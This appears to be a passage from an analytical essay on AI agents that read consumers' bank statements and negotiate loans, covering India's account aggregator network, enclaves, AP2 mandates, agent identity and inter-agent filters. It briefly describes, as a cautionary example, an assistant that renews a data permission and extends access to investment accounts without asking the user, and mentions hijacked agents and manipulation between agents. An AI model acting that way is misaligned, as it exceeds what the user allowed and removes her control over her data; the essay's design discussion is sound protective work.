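Fi Money, an Indian finance app, launched a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking AI systems to outside data. According to SMEStreet's *Fi Money Unveils MCP Server for AI-Based Personal Finance Management*, users can share a combined record of their bank accounts, loans, insurance, pension savings and gold with any AI tool. FF News quotes co-founder Sujith Narayanan calling it a "secure bridge" to the AI tools that users trust. In the United States, First Internet Bank's *Stop Hunting for Your Personal Financial Data* invites customers to connect their accounts to ChatGPT or Claude, so the data passes from the data holder to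 the assistant with no intermediary.

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service with much wider reach. Since June, American subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have been able to link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything.

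That is a sensible protection against theft, but it doesn't limit what the provider learns. If the shopkeeper used such a service, the provider would see her payments to her doctor, her landlord and her brother. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but past conversations and the "financial memories" that ChatGPT saves about the user's goals and debts remain until the user deletes them. FDX expects deletion to be a general problem with agents, because summaries and inferences in an agent's memory are harder to find and erase than a row in a database.

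OpenAI also wants to work with the software company Intuit to let users get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention whether anyone earns a commission. An assistant that reads a person's accounts and also recommends credit would be in much the same position as South Korea's finance apps, for which regulators decided they needed rules on ranking.

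These services advise their users but don't yet bargain with lenders. If they did, a lender would have little reason to trust bank statements that had passed through the borrower's software, unless they carried the bank's digital signature. The lender would still want its own copy from the bank.

### Keeping the intermediary blind and the agent separate

In a third arrangement, a separate agent reads the statements and negotiates, while the aggregator stays data-blind and enforces limits the shopkeeper has set. To enforce them, the aggregator needs to know only which account, how many months and how many fetches she allows.

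The agent would still hold a readable copy of her statements, which its provider could misuse. Sealed computing might prevent that. Gopinath and Kolga's *Aikya*, a June 2026 presentation by Sahamati Labs and Google Cloud, describes a tool that would warn lenders when someone applies for several loans at once. Lenders send encrypted data to an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Before sending anything, a lender checks a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. The enclave releases only a risk signal and wipes its working memory when it shuts down. Aikya was still waiting for regulatory approval at the time, but the presentation lists guardrails for AI agents among the projects that will use the same technology.

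A personal agent in an enclave could read the shopkeeper's statements without its provider being able to, which would remove much of the conflict between data-blindness and advice. The enclave might also make audits more reliable. If the signed statement covered the system prompt as well as the program, an auditor could confirm that users were getting the version it had tested. But an enclave would not stop a program from favouring lenders who pay commission, because it only proves which program is running. It also would not protect anything the agent told a lender.

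Aikya would count data requests about the same person across lenders, so a shopkeeper whose agent was comparing five offers might look like someone taking out five loans. The agent could reduce this risk by negotiating with the lenders first and letting only the chosen one fetch her data.

### What standards bodies have proposed so far

In mid-2026 Sahamati Labs, the innovation arm of the Indian network's industry body, published *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem*, a discussion draft that proposes how to govern agents that act on consumers' financial data. Sahamati Labs asked for views on keeping these agents secure, transparent and in line with consent. The draft is not binding, but Sahamati's newsletter, *Varta* (2026), reports that the Reserve Bank has recognised Sahamati as the network's self-regulatory organisation, so a final version could have real influence.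 The final version would have to settle whether an agent's provider needs a licence and whether an agent may ever approve a consent by itself.

*Semantic Electronic Trust Utility* (2026), another Indian proposal, would tie every action an agent takes to a verified identity, a stated purpose and the minimum access it needs. These are good conditions, but an agent could meet all of them and still choose a loan because it pays a commission.

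In April, FDX knew of no outside body with technical standards specifically for AI agents that use standard interfaces to access financial data that customers have agreed to share. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was still a recurring theme at the November meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards.

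### Proving what the user authorised

When an agent contacts a lender, the lender needs to know that a real customer sent it and what she allowed it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, handles this for purchases with mandates, which are signed records of what the user agreed to. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that other parties can rely on to get her informed consent. The shop keeps her signed approval in case of a dispute.

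If the user will be away, the agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and signs a mandate that lists her conditions. The mandate stays "open" until the agent finds something that meets those conditions. If the merchant is unsure, it can require her to come back and confirm.

AP2 covers payments, not data access, but a conditional mandate could easily list accounts, months and fetches instead of tickets. A mandate may also contain the user's limit, so a lender that had to read the mandate to check it might learn that the shopkeeper would pay up to 14%. In Liu's negotiation tests, an agent that revealed its user's limit lost the whole gain. The aggregator should therefore check her limits on data, and the lender should learn only that the agreed terms fall within them, since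 neither needs to know her highest acceptable rate.

Lenders also need to know which company is responsible for an agent. In *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, which an agent could use to prove its identity, authority and links to an organisation. GLEIF thinks existing law can assign responsibility for what agents do, but that reliable evidence is missing. It also warns that because agents may work in groups and last for only one task, companies will have to issue and cancel credentials constantly, which is hard if an outside body has to approve each one.

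An agent with valid credentials and the user's permission can still be unsafe, because it may have been hijacked. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to verify who runs an agent and whether the user's permission covers the exact action, and then to apply their own limits as well. An agent that works through the user's own browser may present no permission and look just like the user.

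Mandates should also expire. In another of FDX's examples, a user asks an assistant to keep her bank account connected to an app. A year later, the assistant renews the permission without asking her. It then lets the app see her investment accounts as well, again without asking, because that seems to fit her goals.

Identification has drawbacks for users too, and Flanagan asks what it means for them. If the shopkeeper's agent showed every lender the same identifier, lenders could compare records and find out where else she had applied. A different identifier for each lender would prevent that, but a fraud investigator would then need a lawful way to link the identifiers.

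### Standard terms and filters

A mandate sets out what an agent may agree to, but online the company nearly always writes the terms. Under IEEE 7012, a standard for machine-readable privacy terms from the engineers' association IEEE, the user's software instead proposes one of a small set of standard agreements. The company accepts or declines, and both sides keep a record.

The shopkeeper's agent could use such an agreement in place of the lender's vague "credit and related services". A short list of agreements is easy for lawyers to check, like the Creative Commons licences for copyright, but it leaves less room to bargain. The standard also can't make a company answer, and companies running German websites have easily ignored users' stated choices.

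Filters control what the agents can say to each other. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi et al., 2025) describes a set of filters for an assistant that plans a trip with other companies' agents. One filter converts incoming messages into a fixed, task-specific format. Another replaces the user's personal details with a more general version that still suits the task, and a third checks the assistant's plan as it develops. The system derives its rules from earlier simulated conversations. In the simulations, the filters sharply reduced leaks and manipulation, and the assistant could still plan the trip.

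In a loan negotiation, the first filter would drop a question about the shopkeeper's medical costs, because the format would have no field for it. The second filter could turn hundreds of deposits into one figure for average monthly takings.

However, a filter can't stop the lender from learning about the borrower through the permitted fields. If her agent said yes or no to hypothetical interest rates, the lender could find the highest rate she would accept among 128 possible values with seven questions, because each well-chosen question halves the range. Making every offer binding would largely prevent this, since the lender would have to lend at any rate she accepted.

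### One loan request from start to finish

The illustrative, undeployed design below combines a separate agent, a data-blind aggregator, a mandate and filters. India's network has no message for a counter-offer and no field for an agent's mandate, so ReBIT would have to add both.

| Step | Who decides | Who sees what | Who is paid | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The shopkeeper | The aggregator sees her limits on data, and only her agent sees her highest rate | The provider, by a flat fee | The signed mandate |
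| Reading the statements | The agent | The agent, inside an enclave | Nobody | The time and purpose of access |
| The lender's request | The lender's agent | Her agent sees the proposed terms | Nobody | The request, with the lender's signature |
| The counter-offer | Her agent, within the mandate | The lender sees the offer but no statements | Nobody | Every offer, with both sides' signatures |
| Consent | The shopkeeper | The aggregator sees the terms | Nobody | The consent artefact |
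| Transfer | The bank, after checking the artefact | The lender reads the file, and the aggregator can't | The aggregator, the bank and Sahamati, from the lender's fee | The fetch |
| The loan | The lender, then the shopkeeper | Her agent sees the final terms | The lender, through interest | The contract and any commission |

In early December, the shopkeeper uses her aggregator's app to let her agent arrange one loan. The agent may offer at most six months of statements from the shop's account, fetched once, and its authority ends on 31 December. AP2 would also let the agent's provider supply the trusted surface where she sets these limits, but a provider that gained from sharing could suggest generous ones, so she uses the aggregator's app instead. The aggregator has a weaker incentive to do the same, and many users would probably accept whatever limits its app suggested.

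She downloads her statements from her bank and gives them to the agent. It finds that June to November includes Diwali and that the shop's takings in those months support the loan. The agent will negotiate using the wrong figures if she forgets an account or if it misreads a transfer from her brother as a sale.

The lender's agent then asks for 24 months of statements from all her accounts, with a fresh copy every day. The network's caps would block a formal request for this, but the lender can still ask for it in a negotiation. Her agent checks the lender's signature against the network's registry in case an impostor is collecting data, but this check doesn't prevent a genuine lender from asking for more than it needs.

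Her agent offers the lender one-time access to six months of records from the shop's account. The lender replies with an interest rate of 13% for six months of records, or 12.5% for fourteen. The agent has no authority to share fourteen months, so it asks her. On a loan of 200,000 rupees that she repays after a year, the difference is 1,000 rupees, and she decides that keeping the other eight months private is worth more to her than that. Today's consent screen doesn't give her this choice. But the lender may have been willing to lend at 12% for six months of records, and a weak agent wouldn't find out. The lender could also read her refusal as a bad sign.

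The lender now sends a formal request with the agreed terms. The aggregator compares it with the network's caps and the customer's mandate, then asks her to approve it. Sahamati makes the aggregator responsible for authenticating the customer, so the agent can't give this consent for her, though she might still approve the request without reading it.

The bank checks the aggregator's signature and sends the encrypted file. The lender pays for one fetch. The transfer can fail, or the bank can supply incomplete records. Once the lender has the file, neither the mandate nor the enclave affects how the lender uses it.

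If she takes the loan, her agent's authority ends and the enclave wipes her statements. Her agent's log still contains the offers she turned down and what she said about her privacy, and a lender would find that useful the next time she applied. The provider should therefore encrypt the log and give an auditor access only for a specific check.

None of this helps the shopkeeper if the provider left out a lender that pays no commission but would have charged 11.8% for the same six months. Every signature would be valid and her data would have stayed within the limits she chose, but she would have paid 2,400 rupees more than she needed to.
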